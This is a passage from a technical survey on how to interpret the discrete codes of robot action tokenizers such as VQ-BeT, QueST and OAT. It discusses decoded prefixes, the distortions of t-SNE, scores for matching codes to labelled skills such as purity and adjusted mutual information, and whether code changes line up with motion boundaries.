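Replays are therefore evidence about which parts of a name hold across poses. They don't show that the policy would choose the code in those poses. If the decoder receives joint angles, as in SA-VLA, the researcher has to decode the code again for each pose.

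### VQ-BeT's map of single steps

In BlockPush, each combination of VQ-BeT codes decodes to a single step in x and y, so the whole codebook fits in one scatter plot.

The first panel of Lee and colleagues' figure shows 12 points, obtained by decoding the primary codes alone. The second shows all 144 code combinations, coloured by primary code. They interpret the panels as showing coarse clusters that the secondary codes divide into finer ones.

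The second panel is suitable evidence for this because its colours would be thoroughly mixed if the secondary codes moved points as far as the primary codes do. A primary code would then be a poor predictor of a step's direction.

However, k-means with 12 centres would also divide the plane into 12 regions, much as the older Behavior Transformer binned actions. The plot shows that the tokenizer sorts displacements sensibly, but it contains no movement longer than one time step.

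All 1,000 BlockPush demonstrations were generated by a primitive in the older sense, a script written by an engineer, and were divided equally among the four combinations of target and pushing order. If the script's internal steps are available, a researcher could colour each real action by what the script was doing at the time. Any codes that separate approaching from pushing would then be easy to see. Most codes probably contain both, since the tokenizer receives the displacement but no information about the blocks.

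The figure shows every combination as one point, however often it occurs, so dead combinations look as important as common ones. Making each point's area proportional to its count would fix this. The figure also has 12 codes per layer, while the paper's settings for BlockPush have eight.

### The trouble with decoding a primary code alone

The first panel of VQ-BeT's figure raises a more general problem. During training, the decoder receives the sum of a primary and a secondary vector. Decoding a primary code alone gives it only the primary vector, an input it may never have received in training.

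Suppose the latent space is a number line. A primary code lies at 3, and the action chunks assigned to it use only two secondary codes, −1 and +1, equally often. The decoder therefore trains on inputs of 2 and 4. It learns to open the gripper at 2 (a command of +1) and close it at 4 (a command of −1). If a researcher decodes the primary code alone, the input is 3, which does not occur in training. A smooth decoder will probably output a command near 0, a half-closed gripper, although no demonstrator gave that command. The plotted movement would then come from the researcher's choice of input.

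In BlockPush this probably does little harm, because a point between two short steps is another short step. The risk is greater for a chunk of ten actions that includes a gripper command, because a movement halfway between two good ones can be useless.

An easy precaution is to measure how far the primary vector lies from the nearest full sum in the data. If some secondary vector is close to zero, the primary vector alone is close to a familiar input, so the decoded movement is more trustworthy.

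Alternatively, one can skip decoding and plot the median and spread of the real action chunks that share the primary code. Under VQ-BeT's loss, no decoder given only the primary code could do better than this median, and computing it directly avoids feeding the decoder an unfamiliar input.

### OAT trains its decoder on incomplete sequences

Another solution is to include incomplete inputs in training. *OAT* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents a tokenizer whose decoder can work from just the first code or the first several. The tokenizer encodes 32 actions as eight codes, using the same 1,000-point FSQ grid as QueST.

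For each training chunk, the method picks a random number K from 1 to 8, keeps the first K codes, and replaces the rest with a learned "missing" vector. The decoder has to reconstruct all 32 actions from the result. This technique, called nested dropout, always keeps the first code but keeps the eighth only when K is 8, which encourages the encoder to put the most useful information in the earlier codes.

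In OAT, each code can depend on every action in the chunk but only on the codes before it, so the first code can summarize the whole movement. In QueST, the first code depends only on the earliest actions, so decoding the first code means something different in the two tokenizers.

OAT's design makes a dictionary of first codes possible, because there are at most 1,000 of them and the decoder has learned an output for each one that occurs in training. Each entry should still include an overlay of the real chunks, because OAT minimizes squared error and its output can be a mean that matches none of them.

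The paper plots one chunk at four prefix lengths. The chunk's reconstruction error was 0.592 with one code, 0.446 with two, 0.038 with four and 0.009 with eight. The second code removed about a quarter of the error left by the first, and the third and fourth together removed over nine-tenths of what remained. The first code therefore gives only a rough approximation of this chunk, and a name based on it would ignore most of the recoverable detail.

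Liu and colleagues also tested whether the shorter prefixes are good enough to control a robot. The policy predicts the first K codes, the decoder fills in the rest with "missing" vectors, and the robot executes 16 of the 32 decoded actions before the next prediction. They used four collections of simulated manipulation tasks:

| Codes decoded | LIBERO | RoboMimic | Meta-World | RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
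| 1 | 11.7% | 50.8% | 11.3% | 47.7% |
| 2 | 39.8% | 52.5% | 16.4% | 50.3% |
| 4 | 46.4% | 65.3% | 19.5% | 51.7% |
| 8 | 56.3% | 73.1% | 24.4% | 54.6% |
| 8, trained without nested dropout | 35.2% | 61.1% | 17.6% | 48.5% |

On the four short RoboCasa tasks used here, such as closing a drawer, the first code alone achieves almost nine-tenths of the full success rate, compared with about a fifth on LIBERO's long tasks. So how much of a skill the first code captures depends heavily on the task.

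Two physical tasks gave similar results. With one, two, four and eight codes, the robot put a ball in a cup in 7, 11, 13 and 16 of 20 trials, and stacked cups in 3, 9, 12 and 16. Liu and colleagues report that with only the first few codes, the robot often came visually close to success but failed at the final insertion. These results are better evidence for a coarse-to-fine order than a plot of decoded paths, because they show how leaving out the later codes affects task success.

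Nested dropout makes prefixes decodable and also improves performance. Without it, the same architecture did worse even with all eight codes (last row of the table).

But some tasks don't follow the average trend. In a LIBERO task of putting a book in a caddy, success was 81.2% with two codes, 86.0% with four and only 70.8% with eight. The standard errors of the last two figures are 2.1 and 4.5 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Perhaps the policy predicts the later codes badly in this task and spoils a movement that was already good enough. Whatever the reason, success at each prefix length depends on the policy's predictions as well as on what the codes contain.

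These experiments don't test whether a first code has a recognizable meaning, but they do ensure that when someone plots a decoded first code, the decoder is performing a task it was trained on.

### VQ-Style drops whole layers

A similar case from human animation uses residual layers, which makes it a closer match to VQ-BeT. *VQ-Style* (Zargarbashi, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for transferring the style of one recorded movement, such as walking like a zombie, to another. The tokenizer picks a random number n for each training example and gives the decoder the sum of only the first n layers, so the decoder is trained on inputs that include the first layer alone.

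Decoding only the first layer removed most of the style, while the path, foot placement and general action stayed close to the original. In the supposedly neutral walks, however, the character held its hands out to the sides, unlike in the examples labelled "Neutral" in the dataset. Zargarbashi and colleagues attribute this to how stylized the whole dataset is. The first layer apparently stores something like an average over many styles, which a viewer could easily mistake for the basic form of the movement.

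They also changed some codes while holding others fixed. They took the first-layer codes from one clip and the later codes from another, decoded the sum, and asked a separately trained classifier which style it saw. This improves on looking at a few examples, since the classifier can score every swap in the same way. The table gives the share of swaps in which it recognized the intended style:

| Training | Intended style recognized | Error in the path |
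|---|---|---|
| No losses based on style labels | 55.86% | 0.076 m |
| Later layers grouped by style label | 68.95% | 0.074 m |
| Style information removed from the first layer | 73.24% | 0.081 m |
| Both | 87.50% | 0.077 m |

Residual layers separated path from style to a useful extent without labels. The remaining 32 points came from training the tokenizer with information about which clips shared a style. A robot tokenizer trained only to reconstruct actions lacks that information, so we should not expect VQ-BeT to show the clean separation seen in VQ-Style's best pictures.

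When the content clip supplied the first two layers instead of only the first, and the style clip supplied the rest, the output looked almost the same as the content clip, so most of the style must be in the second layer. Swapping layers between clips is a good way to locate information in a residual codebook, provided the decoder has learned to handle the mixed inputs.

The names are still partly conventional. Zargarbashi and colleagues note that one of their datasets labels kicking as content and another as style. Plotting a decoded kick could not show which label is correct.

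### QueST's map of the skill space

QueST has too many sequences to plot them all, so Mete and colleagues plot the embeddings instead. They use t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional points on a plane so that neighbours tend to stay together.

Each point in their figure represents one time step in an episode and is plotted from the joined embeddings of all the codes that describe the chunk at that step. The episodes come from the first 11 tasks in LIBERO-90, in four groups of similar tasks, and the shading shows how far each episode has progressed. According to the caption, approaching, picking and placing motions line up across tasks. Mete and colleagues conclude that the encoder has learned a "semantically meaningful skill-space".

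The plot can support the claim that chunks from similar phases of different tasks have similar embeddings. This similarity could help a policy use what it learns from one task in others, but it doesn't mean that any code or sequence of codes has a fixed meaning.

In QueST, two chunks with no codes in common can have much closer embeddings than two chunks that share seven of their eight codes. If two chunks' codes differ by one grid step in each of the eight positions, their joined embeddings are only √8 ≈ 2.8 apart on the unscaled grid. If two chunks instead share seven codes and differ as much as possible in the eighth, they are much further apart. The grid's four dimensions have 8, 5, 5 and 5 levels, so that one code can change by 7, 4, 4 and 4 steps, which gives a distance of √(49 + 16 + 16 + 16) ≈ 9.8. An embedding plot would therefore tend to put the first pair close together, even though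 their count of shared codes is zero.

The phases in the figure are also grouped by eye. "Approaching" covers a large part of most manipulation episodes, and episodes in similar tasks tend to go through the same phases in the same order. Shading by progress will therefore line up whenever the movements do, regardless of what the encoder contributed.

### Which distances t-SNE distorts

T-SNE begins by turning distances into probabilities. For a point xᵢ, the probability of picking xⱼ as its neighbour is

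p(j | i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²),

where the sum runs over all the other points. The width σᵢ differs from point to point. The method chooses it so that the neighbour probabilities have a set perplexity, such as 30, which means that each point has about 30 effective neighbours. The method then averages the two directions for each pair, and moves points around on the plane until similar probabilities, computed from the distances there, match as well as possible.

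Because every point gets its own σᵢ, the sizes of clusters in the plot are unreliable. Suppose embeddings are 0.01 apart while the robot briefly stands nearly still, and 1 apart during a long reach. The method uses a σ about 100 times larger for the reach, so the neighbour probabilities come out alike in both groups. The plot can then show the two clusters as the same size, even though the robot barely moved in one of them.

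Distances between separate clusters are also unreliable. With σ = 1, a point 10 units away has a weight of exp(−50), and one 100 units away has a weight of exp(−5,000). Both weights are practically zero, so they barely distinguish the nearer point from the farther one. The gap between two clusters on the plot, whether narrow or wide, may therefore be a poor guide to how similar they are.

Short distances are more trustworthy than long ones, but overlap between chunks complicates them in robot data. QueST chunks are 32 actions long, so two chunks that start 15 steps apart share 17 actions. A point's 30 nearest neighbours can therefore be the 15 chunks before it and the 15 after it in the same episode. The plot will then show smooth strands because movement is continuous, and the relative positions of strands from different tasks will depend on much weaker information.

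### Controls for an embedding plot

The section of the QueST paper that presents the plot includes no comparison plots. Three would make it much easier to interpret:

| Plot the same time steps using | If the phases line up equally well |
|---|---|
| The raw action chunks | The demonstrations were already similar before encoding |
| An encoder with random, untrained weights | Training isn't needed to produce the pattern |
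| Other random seeds, for both t-SNE and the tokenizer | The pattern isn't an accident of one layout or one training run |

In QueST, each raw chunk has 32 actions of seven numbers, or 224 numbers in total. A plot of the raw chunks may well show much the same phases, since approaching with an open gripper differs from carrying something with a closed one at nearly every step. An untrained encoder might also preserve much of this structure, because a smooth network maps similar inputs to similar outputs even before training.

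Rerunning t-SNE with a new seed shows whether the layout is stable for one trained encoder. Varying the perplexity would also help. Retraining the tokenizer with a new seed shows whether the method regularly produces the same organization.

Researchers can avoid most of the problems by looking for neighbours in the original space, before t-SNE. For each chunk, they can find the nearest chunk from a different task and check whether both come from the same phase. Excluding the chunk's own task also prevents matches between overlapping chunks. Researchers can then compare the percentage of same-phase matches for QueST's embeddings, the raw actions and the untrained encoder.

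VQ-Style includes more comparisons in its t-SNE plots, which show each layer separately, with and without the label-based losses, and for styles the tokenizer hadn't seen in training. Even without those losses, styles clustered weakly in the second layer, but they stayed mixed in the first. Both layers were plotted with t-SNE, so the method alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The plots don't measure how strong the clustering is, so the classifier's scores are more useful.

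### A codebook that looked more interpretable than it was

The most careful check of single codes concerns images. In *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited*, Eaton, Balloch and colleagues (2024) studied IRIS, an agent that learns to predict how its environment will change and represents each image with codes from a codebook of 512. They trained it on Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and examined whether each code stood for something recognizable, such as water or a tree.

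An image code has no decoded movement to plot, so they needed a way to find the part of the picture it relates to. They used Grad-CAM, which scores regions of an image by how strongly they influence a chosen part of a network. Their procedure had five steps:

1. Run the trained agent and record which codes it uses for each image.
2. Compute a Grad-CAM heatmap for each code, masking out the others.
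3. Cut out the regions with high scores, ignoring very small ones.
4. Turn each cut-out into a vector with ResNet50, a standard image classifier trained on photographs.
5. For each code, average the cosine similarity between its vectors and their mean.

A code that always highlighted water would have similar cut-outs and a high score. As a baseline, Eaton and colleagues calculated the same score for randomly chosen cut-outs.

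Discarding the heatmaps that were zero everywhere, about 90% of the total, left 205,231 heatmaps for 477 codes. Most codes scored barely better than the random cut-outs. Only a handful were clearly consistent, including codes for stone, grass and water, and one that focused on the numbers in the agent's inventory. Even among the ten highest-scoring codes with at least 500 cut-outs, only a few formed tight clusters in a t-SNE plot, and some formed several clusters.

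Selected examples can easily mislead. A figure with only the stone, grass and water codes would have made the codebook look readable. To avoid this, Eaton and colleagues chose codes by frequency, showing examples from the most common code, the tenth most common and the code with median frequency.

Two pairs of codes had more consistent cut-outs than single codes did, but each pair occurred in only about 0.1% of observations. The cut-outs for one pair, codes 344 and 424, were extremely consistent, but they all came from a single episode in which successive images hardly changed. Twenty consecutive chunks from one robot demonstration can look consistent for the same reason when overlaid.

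The consistency score can make a code look vague even when a person could describe it easily. If a code has two clear meanings that occur equally often and have unrelated vectors, each vector has a similarity of only about 0.71 to their mean. The score also makes rare codes look more consistent than they are, because each vector contributes to the mean it is compared with. For n completely unrelated vectors of equal length, the similarity is 1/√n, which is 0.5 for four vectors and 0.1 for a hundred. A baseline should therefore use as many random examples as the code has. Because this second bias raises scores, it can't account for the negative result. ResNet50 might, since it was trained on photographs and could miss distinctions that matter in a simple game.

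Eaton and colleagues suggest that the codes lack clear meanings because the network is trained only to reconstruct the whole image from all the codes together. Each encoded vector can also depend on the entire image, so nothing in training encourages the network to confine an object to one code. QueST's decoder similarly uses all eight codes.

Still, the study examined image codes, so it doesn't settle the question for actions. A VQ-BeT combination describes a complete action or chunk, so nobody has to work out which part of the input it refers to. Robot movements also vary in far fewer ways than game images. Action codes can still be checked the same way, by choosing codes before looking at their pictures, counting how many episodes the examples come from, and comparing each code's chunks with a random set of the same size.

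## Testing whether codes match nameable skills

Chunks that share a code may look alike without matching anything people would call a skill. To test for a match, a researcher labels the chunks without knowing their codes, then checks whether a chunk's code helps to predict its label. The labels have to come first, because someone who has already seen a code's chunks grouped together can almost always think of a name for them.

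### Choosing the labels

It is best to fix the list of labels in advance. *PrimitiveVLA* (2026) lists 11 primitives, defined by how the robot moves. For example, a "lift" is a vertical movement while holding an object, and a "move" is a horizontal one. Some definitions overlap, since "grasp" includes a preliminary lift. Annotators therefore need a rule for chunks that fit two labels, such as choosing the one that fits most of the time steps.

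Everyday verbs can be too broad as labels. Wei, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *LexiconVLA*, point out that "open" covers pulling out a drawer, swinging a door on its hinge and flipping up a lid. If all three have the same label, the test won't reward a codebook for separating them. Their AtomAction dataset avoids this by using 18 action types defined by the mechanism of the movement. It has 57,803 labelled segments from 69 tasks in the RLBench simulator, so a codebook for RLBench could be tested on it without new annotation.

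In a simulator, a short program can also label chunks from physical events. It might label a chunk a "reach" if the open gripper touches nothing and gets closer to an object, and a "carry" if an object moves with the closed gripper. Labels based on contact are more independent of the codes than labels based on the gripper command. The tokenizer encodes that command, so labels based on it will partly agree with the codes by construction. For the same reason, the motion names in *CoBoVLA* (2026) can't be used to test the codes they describe, because they come from each code's average movement command.

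Human annotators should see the clips in random order, with the codes hidden. At least two people should label the same clips, because if they often disagree, no codebook can match both of them. Cohen's kappa measures their agreement beyond chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of clips on which they agree and p_e is the share expected if each person assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Suppose both annotators use "reach" for 55% of the clips, "carry" for 25%, and "grasp" and "release" for 10% each. Then p_e = 0.55² + 0.25² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.385. If they agree on 85% of the clips, κ is 0.465/0.615, or about 0.76. With a much lower kappa, a poor match between codes and labels could be the fault of the labels.

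### Naming codes on one half of the data

The researcher then splits the data in two by demonstration, because splitting by chunk would put nearly identical, overlapping chunks in both halves. In the first half, the researcher names each code with the label that most of its chunks have. The names stay fixed, and the score is the share of chunks in the second half whose label matches the name of their code. A code that never occurs in the first half can take the most common label overall.

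The unit to name in VQ-BeT is a full combination of codes, while in QueST it is either a group of similar code sequences or a single code at a fixed position.

The corresponding score within the naming half is called purity. If n(c, y) is the number of chunks with code c and label y, and N is the number of chunks, then

purity = (1/N) Σ_c max_y n(c, y).

*From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) uses the same measure for groups of features in language models. The measure also works for a single code. If a code covers 200 chunks and 120 of them are labeled "reach", its purity is 60%.

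A purity of 0.60 is weak evidence of a match if reaches are common overall. If 55% of all chunks are reaches, the code's lift (its purity divided by the label's overall share) is only 0.60/0.55 ≈ 1.09. A random sample of 200 chunks would contain 110 reaches on average, with a standard deviation of about 7, so the code's 120 is well within the range of chance. Overlap between chunks weakens the evidence further.

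Suppose another code has 90 releases among its 200 chunks, in data where releases make up 5%. Its purity is lower, at 45%, but its lift is 9. This code is far more informative about what the robot is doing than the "reach" code, although most people would hesitate to call it the "release" code when more than half its chunks are something else.

### Why larger codebooks look purer

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 chunks in the naming half and two equally common labels, and a program assigns the codes at random, in groups of equal size. The codes mean nothing, yet purity rises with their number:

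| Codes | Chunks per code | Expected purity | Expected accuracy on the other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 54% | 50% |
| 100 | 10 | 62% | 50% |
| 250 | 4 | 69% | 50% |
| 500 | 2 | 75% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 100% | 50% |

With two equally common labels and two chunks per code, half the codes have matching labels by chance and the other half have one of each, so choosing the best label for each code matches 75% of the chunks. Choosing the labels on one half of the data and testing them on the other removes this effect.

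It still leaves larger codebooks with some advantage. Given enough data, splitting a real code into smaller ones can't make its labels harder to predict, and it often makes them easier. A codebook with 256 codes will therefore usually score higher than one with 16, even if 100 of its codes are named "reach" and differ only in direction. It is fairest to compare codebooks with about the same number of codes in use, and to report how many codes share each name. The perplexity of the codes within one label gives the effective number of codes that share it, so a perplexity of 12 for releases means that no single code represents them.

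### Mutual information and its correction for chance

Purity uses only the most common label in each code. Mutual information uses all of them. For labels Y and codes C, it is

I(Y; C) = Σ p(y, c) log₂ [ p(y, c) / (p(y) p(c)) ] = H(Y) − H(Y | C),

where H(Y) is the entropy of the labels, in bits, and H(Y | C) is the average entropy that remains once the code is known. In the example of the "reach" code, the uncertainty about whether a chunk is a reach is 0.993 bits before we know the code and 0.971 bits after, so the code tells us almost nothing.

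Mutual information has the same problem as purity, because random codes seem to carry some information in any finite sample. For K codes, L labels and N independent chunks, the expected amount is roughly (K − 1)(L − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits. With six labels and 5,000 chunks, that is about 0.01 bits for 16 codes but 0.18 bits for 256. Adjusted mutual information subtracts this chance level, E:

AMI = (I − E) / (½[H(Y) + H(C)] − E).

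The score averages zero for random codes and equals one when codes and labels divide the chunks identically. A codebook with several codes for each label scores lower, even if the label can always be predicted correctly from the code. With four equally common labels and four codes for each, I is 2 bits, H(Y) is 2 and H(C) is 4, so in a large sample the score is 2/3. This lower score is reasonable if the claim is that each code is a distinct skill. If the claim is only that a person can identify the skill from the code, dividing by H(Y) − E is fairer, and this codebook would score 1.

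Reporting H(C) as well shows readers how varied the codes are. *GDLAM* (2026) reports it alongside a measure of how much information latent codes carry about a robot's actions, to rule out that a higher score merely reflects more diverse codes.

### What the score needs to beat

If the names correctly predict 72% of the labels in the other half of the data, and always guessing "reach" would be right 55% of the time, the codes seem to contain some information about the skills.

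But k-means on the raw chunks, the comparison suggested for overlays, might predict 71%, in which case the learned codebook has added little. The gripper command alone is also worth trying, since it may already separate most reaches from carries.

Shuffling the labels shows how high a score can get by chance. But neighbouring chunks tend to share both a code and a label, and shuffling labels one by one breaks up these runs and makes the chance score too low. A better method shifts the whole series of labels along each demonstration by a random amount, wrapping around at the end. Repeating this a thousand times gives a range of chance scores to compare with the real one.

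The researcher should also retrain the tokenizer with a new seed and name the codes again. If one run has a clear "release" code and the next spreads releases over eight mixed codes, the first code arose by chance. The adjusted mutual information between the two runs' code assignments measures how similarly they divide the same chunks.

Finally, the researcher can name the codes on some tasks and use those names to predict labels on others. This is the most direct test of whether a name applies to new tasks. If accuracy falls from 72% on familiar tasks to 57% on new ones, most of the names described behavior specific to particular tasks.

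### Movements and purposes

The result also depends heavily on the kind of name. A name can be kinematic, describing only movement ("move left with the gripper open"), or purposive, describing what the movement is for ("reach for the cup"). Zhong and colleagues similarly distinguish abstract plans from concrete motions in language descriptions of actions.

An encoder that receives only actions must give two identical chunks the same code, whatever they are for. Suppose 100 identical chunks lower an open gripper by 5 cm, and in 70 of them the robot is reaching for a cup, while in the other 30 it is about to push a button. No tokenizer of this kind can get more than 70 of those purposive labels right. More generally, a code computed from the actions can't carry more information about the purpose than the actions do:

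I(purpose; code) ≤ I(purpose; actions).

A classifier trained on the raw action chunks gives a useful estimate of how well the codes can match nameable skills at best. If the classifier can't distinguish reaching for a cup from reaching for a button, we shouldn't expect the codes to distinguish them either.

Names that describe a purpose may still score well above chance because purposes and movements are often correlated. In a dataset with absolute poses, the cup might always be on the left, so a code for moving to the left would predict "reach for the cup" almost perfectly. New demonstrations with the cup in a different place would show that the code represents a location.

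A tokenizer trained with images or language still gives identical actions identical codes if its encoder receives only actions. The tokenizer of Kang and colleagues, for example, needs only its action encoder, quantizer and decoder once it is trained. *ARP* (2026) builds on QueST's tokenizer and aligns image features with the encoded actions. A stop-gradient keeps this objective from changing the quantizer, so the images help the policy choose codes but don't affect what the codes contain.

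The encoder needs more information than the actions alone to separate movements by purpose. Wei and colleagues give theirs 39 numbers per time step, including joint torques and the contact forces on the gripper, so its input differs when the gripper closes on a cup rather than on air. Labeling the purposes also requires more than the actions. *Act with Intent* (2026) gives its labeling model the current observation, the actions and a video of the same interval, and the model writes a statement of purpose for each segment.

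According to *Mimic Intent, Not Just Trajectories* (2026), codes from vector-quantized autoencoders often preserve low-level kinematics rather than intent. One would expect this from an action-only tokenizer, and it needn't count against the codes if people give them kinematic names.

### How much of a verb survives in the codes

Li, Jangir and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Reconstruction*, come closest to a labelling test. Their labels are the verbs in instructions that people wrote for BridgeV2, a dataset of people controlling a physical robot arm. They kept 17 verbs, such as "move", "put" and "fold", which covered 27,271 demonstrations. They trained classifiers to predict the verb and estimated mutual information from the errors on held-out demonstrations.

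The continuous trajectories contained an estimated 1.26 bits about the verb. Li, Jangir and colleagues also tested three kinds of tokenizer: fixed bins for each dimension, FAST, and a vector-quantized autoencoder with residual layers. The codes from all three contained less information about the verb than the trajectories did, and the gap generally widened as compression increased. Some of the gap could come from the classifiers, which may be worse at extracting information from codes than from trajectories. But the trend with compression fits the idea that small reconstruction errors can erase details that distinguish one verb from another.

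The same study measured how much verbs depend on movement and on outcome. It trained one classifier to predict the verb from the actions, another from the first and last frames, and a third from both. Adding the actions to the frames provided 0.059 more bits of information about the verb, while adding the frames to the actions provided 0.282. The actions added nothing for "fold", where the result is easy to see, and about two-thirds of their contribution came from "move" and "put". So even perfect action codes would leave out part of what people mean by these verbs.

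Each demonstration has only one verb, although a "put" normally includes a reach, a grasp, a carry and a release. The 1.26 bits therefore apply to whole trajectories, and a classifier could recover the verb from the order of the codes even if no single code matched a nameable skill.

Li, Jangir and colleagues also trained SALT, a tokenizer that adds a language objective to the residual autoencoder. A frozen vision-language model has to reproduce the instruction from the quantized vectors of the whole demonstration. SALT closed the information gap, and some of its codes became highly selective for verbs such as "flip", which the other tokenizers spread over mixed codes. Policies using SALT succeeded in 71.9% of simulated trials, compared with 42.7% for policies using the same kind of tokenizer without the language objective. This is good evidence that verb-like codes can be trained, and it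 suggests that training for reconstruction alone doesn't reliably produce them.

### RoboCode's overlapping codes

Other recent work claims reusable primitives without using ordinary codes. In RoboCode, which Peng, Amarsaikhan and Soltani (2026), in *ROBOCODE*, trained on five simulated tasks with cubes and pegs, several codebook entries can be active at once. The encoder turns a chunk of 16 actions into a vector z, and each of the 32 entries e_k gets a gate between 0 and 1:

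g_k = σ(γ(cos(z, e_k) − δ)).

The gate rises with the cosine similarity between the entry and the chunk. δ sets the similarity at which the gate reaches one half, γ sets how sharply it rises, and the function σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The decoder receives the sum of all entries, each multiplied by its gate. Peng and colleagues trained this model on 30,610 chunks from 4,620 demonstrations, then froze it and trained a separate network for each task to predict the gates from the positions of the objects and the robot.

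The evidence about meaning is a plot of the three chunks that activate each of four codes most strongly. Code 3 varies a lot in the first half of the chunk and has almost constant commands after step 8 or 9, while code 1 fluctuates rapidly, especially in the second half. These observations describe the shapes of the curves, and the codes are identified only by number. The three strongest examples may not be typical of a code. The plots also scale the actions separately for each task, so curves of the same height from different tasks can represent movements of different sizes.

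Peng and colleagues also measured how many trajectories use each code. Code 15 was common in several tasks, codes 2, 3, 4 and 6 were common in both tasks that involve grasping and lifting a cube, and code 29 appeared mainly in stacking. They suggest that the shared codes may reflect shared parts of the movement.

That may be right, but a trajectory counts as using a code if the gate exceeds 0.1 in even one chunk, so longer trajectories are more likely to count. Picking up a cube takes 8.9 chunks on average and pushing one takes 4.7. If a code had a 10% chance of passing the threshold in each chunk, independently, in both tasks, it would appear in 61% of the picking trajectories and 39% of the pushing ones. The difference would look like specialization even though the rate per chunk was the same. Counting chunks instead of trajectories would solve this.

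RoboCode's policies succeeded in 75.6% of trials on average, compared with 68.8% for ACT, a policy that predicts action chunks directly. About 70% of that lead comes from a single task, standing a peg upright. The paper includes no independent labels, k-means baseline, shuffled-label control or second seed. Its introduction mentions ablations and transfer experiments, but the results include neither.

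The labelling test needs a small change for soft gates, because each chunk has 32 gate values instead of one code. A linear classifier can predict the label from all 32 values, and its weights show which codes go with which label. For comparison, the same kind of classifier could use the chunk's similarities to 32 k-means centres.

### Hand motions shared with a humanoid

In *Tokens of Motion*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) learn primitives from recordings of human hands and reuse them on a humanoid robot. Their system divides each recording into short segments and describes each segment with one of 16 codes for the hand's path through space, one of 4 codes for the distance between the thumb and index finger, and three continuous numbers for rotation. The decoder also receives the hand's starting state, and it outputs only the net change over the segment.

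Ren and colleagues describe these primitives as local motions, "not predefined semantic subtasks". They don't name the codes, but the design suits kinematic names such as "up and to the left". As with SA-VLA, any such name would need checking from several starting positions.

The codebooks were trained on EgoDex, a large set of human recordings, and applied unchanged to the other datasets. All 16 path codes stayed in use, and the effective number of codes was 10.2 on EgoDex, 8.6 on a second human dataset and 13.2 on the humanoid. With a new decoder for the humanoid, the median error in the hand's final position was 45% of the median distance moved. On the second human dataset, with the original decoder, it was 81%. The same codes therefore occur across datasets, but this doesn't show that a code has the same role in each.

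A further experiment runs the labelling test in the opposite direction, by predicting the path code from the situation at the start of a segment:

| Information available | Human hands | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| None (always the most common code) | 35.0% | 22.6% |
| Starting state | 36.4% | 30.6% |
| Task name | Not reported | 22.8% |
| Starting state and task name | Not reported | 34.0% |
| Starting state, task name and image | 40.4% | Not reported |
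| Starting state and task name, using the predictor for human hands | Not applicable | 7.5% |

These results are easier to interpret against a baseline that always predicts the most common code. An accuracy of 40.4% among 16 codes is far above the 6.25% expected from random guessing, but its lift over this baseline is only 1.15. For the humanoid, knowing only the task name barely improves on the baseline. This makes sense if every task uses many of the same small movements, and it is a reason not to name codes after tasks.

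The predictor trained on human hands does little better than random guessing on the humanoid. People and the robot apparently use the same codes in different circumstances, even though the encoder assigns the codes in the same way. A name that describes a code's motion might apply to both people and the robot, while a name based on when the code occurs probably wouldn't. Ren and colleagues also held out 37 of 124 task names, and adding language lowered accuracy on those tasks by 0.8 points.

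These comparisons are more informative than RoboCode's, but they test how predictable the codes are rather than whether anyone would recognize them. A next step would be to label segments of human movement, use those labels to name the codes, and then predict labels for the humanoid.

### Queries and experts chosen by a router

Mixture of Action Queries uses learned vectors, called queries, instead of quantized codes. Many policies feed the same queries into a decoder to generate every chunk. In *Making Your Action Policies Interpretable*, a workshop paper, Choi, Joo and colleagues (2026) replace these with a small set of queries and a router, a network that uses the images and the instruction to set how much each query contributes to the chunk. They report better performance in simulation and on physical robots, and write in the abstract that the router assigns consistent queries to the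 same primitives across tasks.

The abstract gives neither a figure for this consistency nor any indication of who decided which chunks were the same primitive. If those people could see the queries, they may have grouped the chunks to match them. Labels from people who couldn't see the queries would allow a proper score.

The router sees the scene, so a query can in principle match a purpose, while an action-only code can't distinguish purposes when the movements are identical. But the router could also pick one query whenever a mug is in view, so a fair baseline would be a classifier that predicts the labels from the task and the time elapsed. In *Mixture of Action Expert Embeddings*, an earlier design by the same group, each embedding belonged to one task and a classifier trained on task labels set the mixture. A match between embeddings and tasks was not a discovery in that design, because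 the names came from the training data.

In *Emergent Compositional Skills in Mixture-of-Experts VLAs*, Shah, Jhaveri and colleagues (2026) report on a similar design in more detail. A router chooses among 16 small add-on networks called experts. After watching rollouts, they identified skills for three of the experts: A carries a grasped object to its final position, B releases an object and retracts, and C approaches and grasps objects with thin handles. Six of the 16 experts were largely unused.

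They counted how often the router chose each expert for each task, not for each labelled movement. Two experts each received 35 to 45% of the selections in the same five tasks and almost none elsewhere. Two others received about two-thirds of the selections in one task each. An expert that is active for two-thirds of a task probably does more than one thing in it.

The names are also hard to apply consistently. Expert C is supposed to grasp objects with thin handles, but the paper also describes an Expert C grasping a book and a stove dial. The letters may not refer to the same experts throughout, however. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that many of the learned skills are uninterpretable and that experts sometimes do things unrelated to their names. Annotators could measure how often an expert's behavior doesn't match its name by labelling the rollouts without knowing which expert was active.

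## Testing whether code changes mark motion segments

The labelling tests give each chunk one label, even if the robot finishes a reach and starts a grasp inside it. A code that covers one motion segment should also start and end when the movement does. To test this, a researcher compares when the code changes with the boundaries that annotators marked.

### A chunk's edges fall where the window falls

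VQ-BeT, QueST and VQ-VLA divide demonstrations into windows with a fixed number of steps. For example, *TOAST* (Shirai, Motoda et al., 2026) ran VQ-VLA's tokenizer on two five-step windows for each ten-step chunk, so a boundary between windows fell after the fifth step of every chunk, whether the arm was mid-reach or had just closed its gripper.

Suppose a reach ends at step 17 and the windows have edges at 15 and 20. The window between those edges contains the last two steps of the reach and the first three of the next movement, so no single name fits it. Starting the windows two steps later would put an edge at 17 without changing the robot's movement. Mete and colleagues acknowledge that a sampled chunk may contain several primitives of different lengths and starting points, which is one reason they give each chunk several codes.

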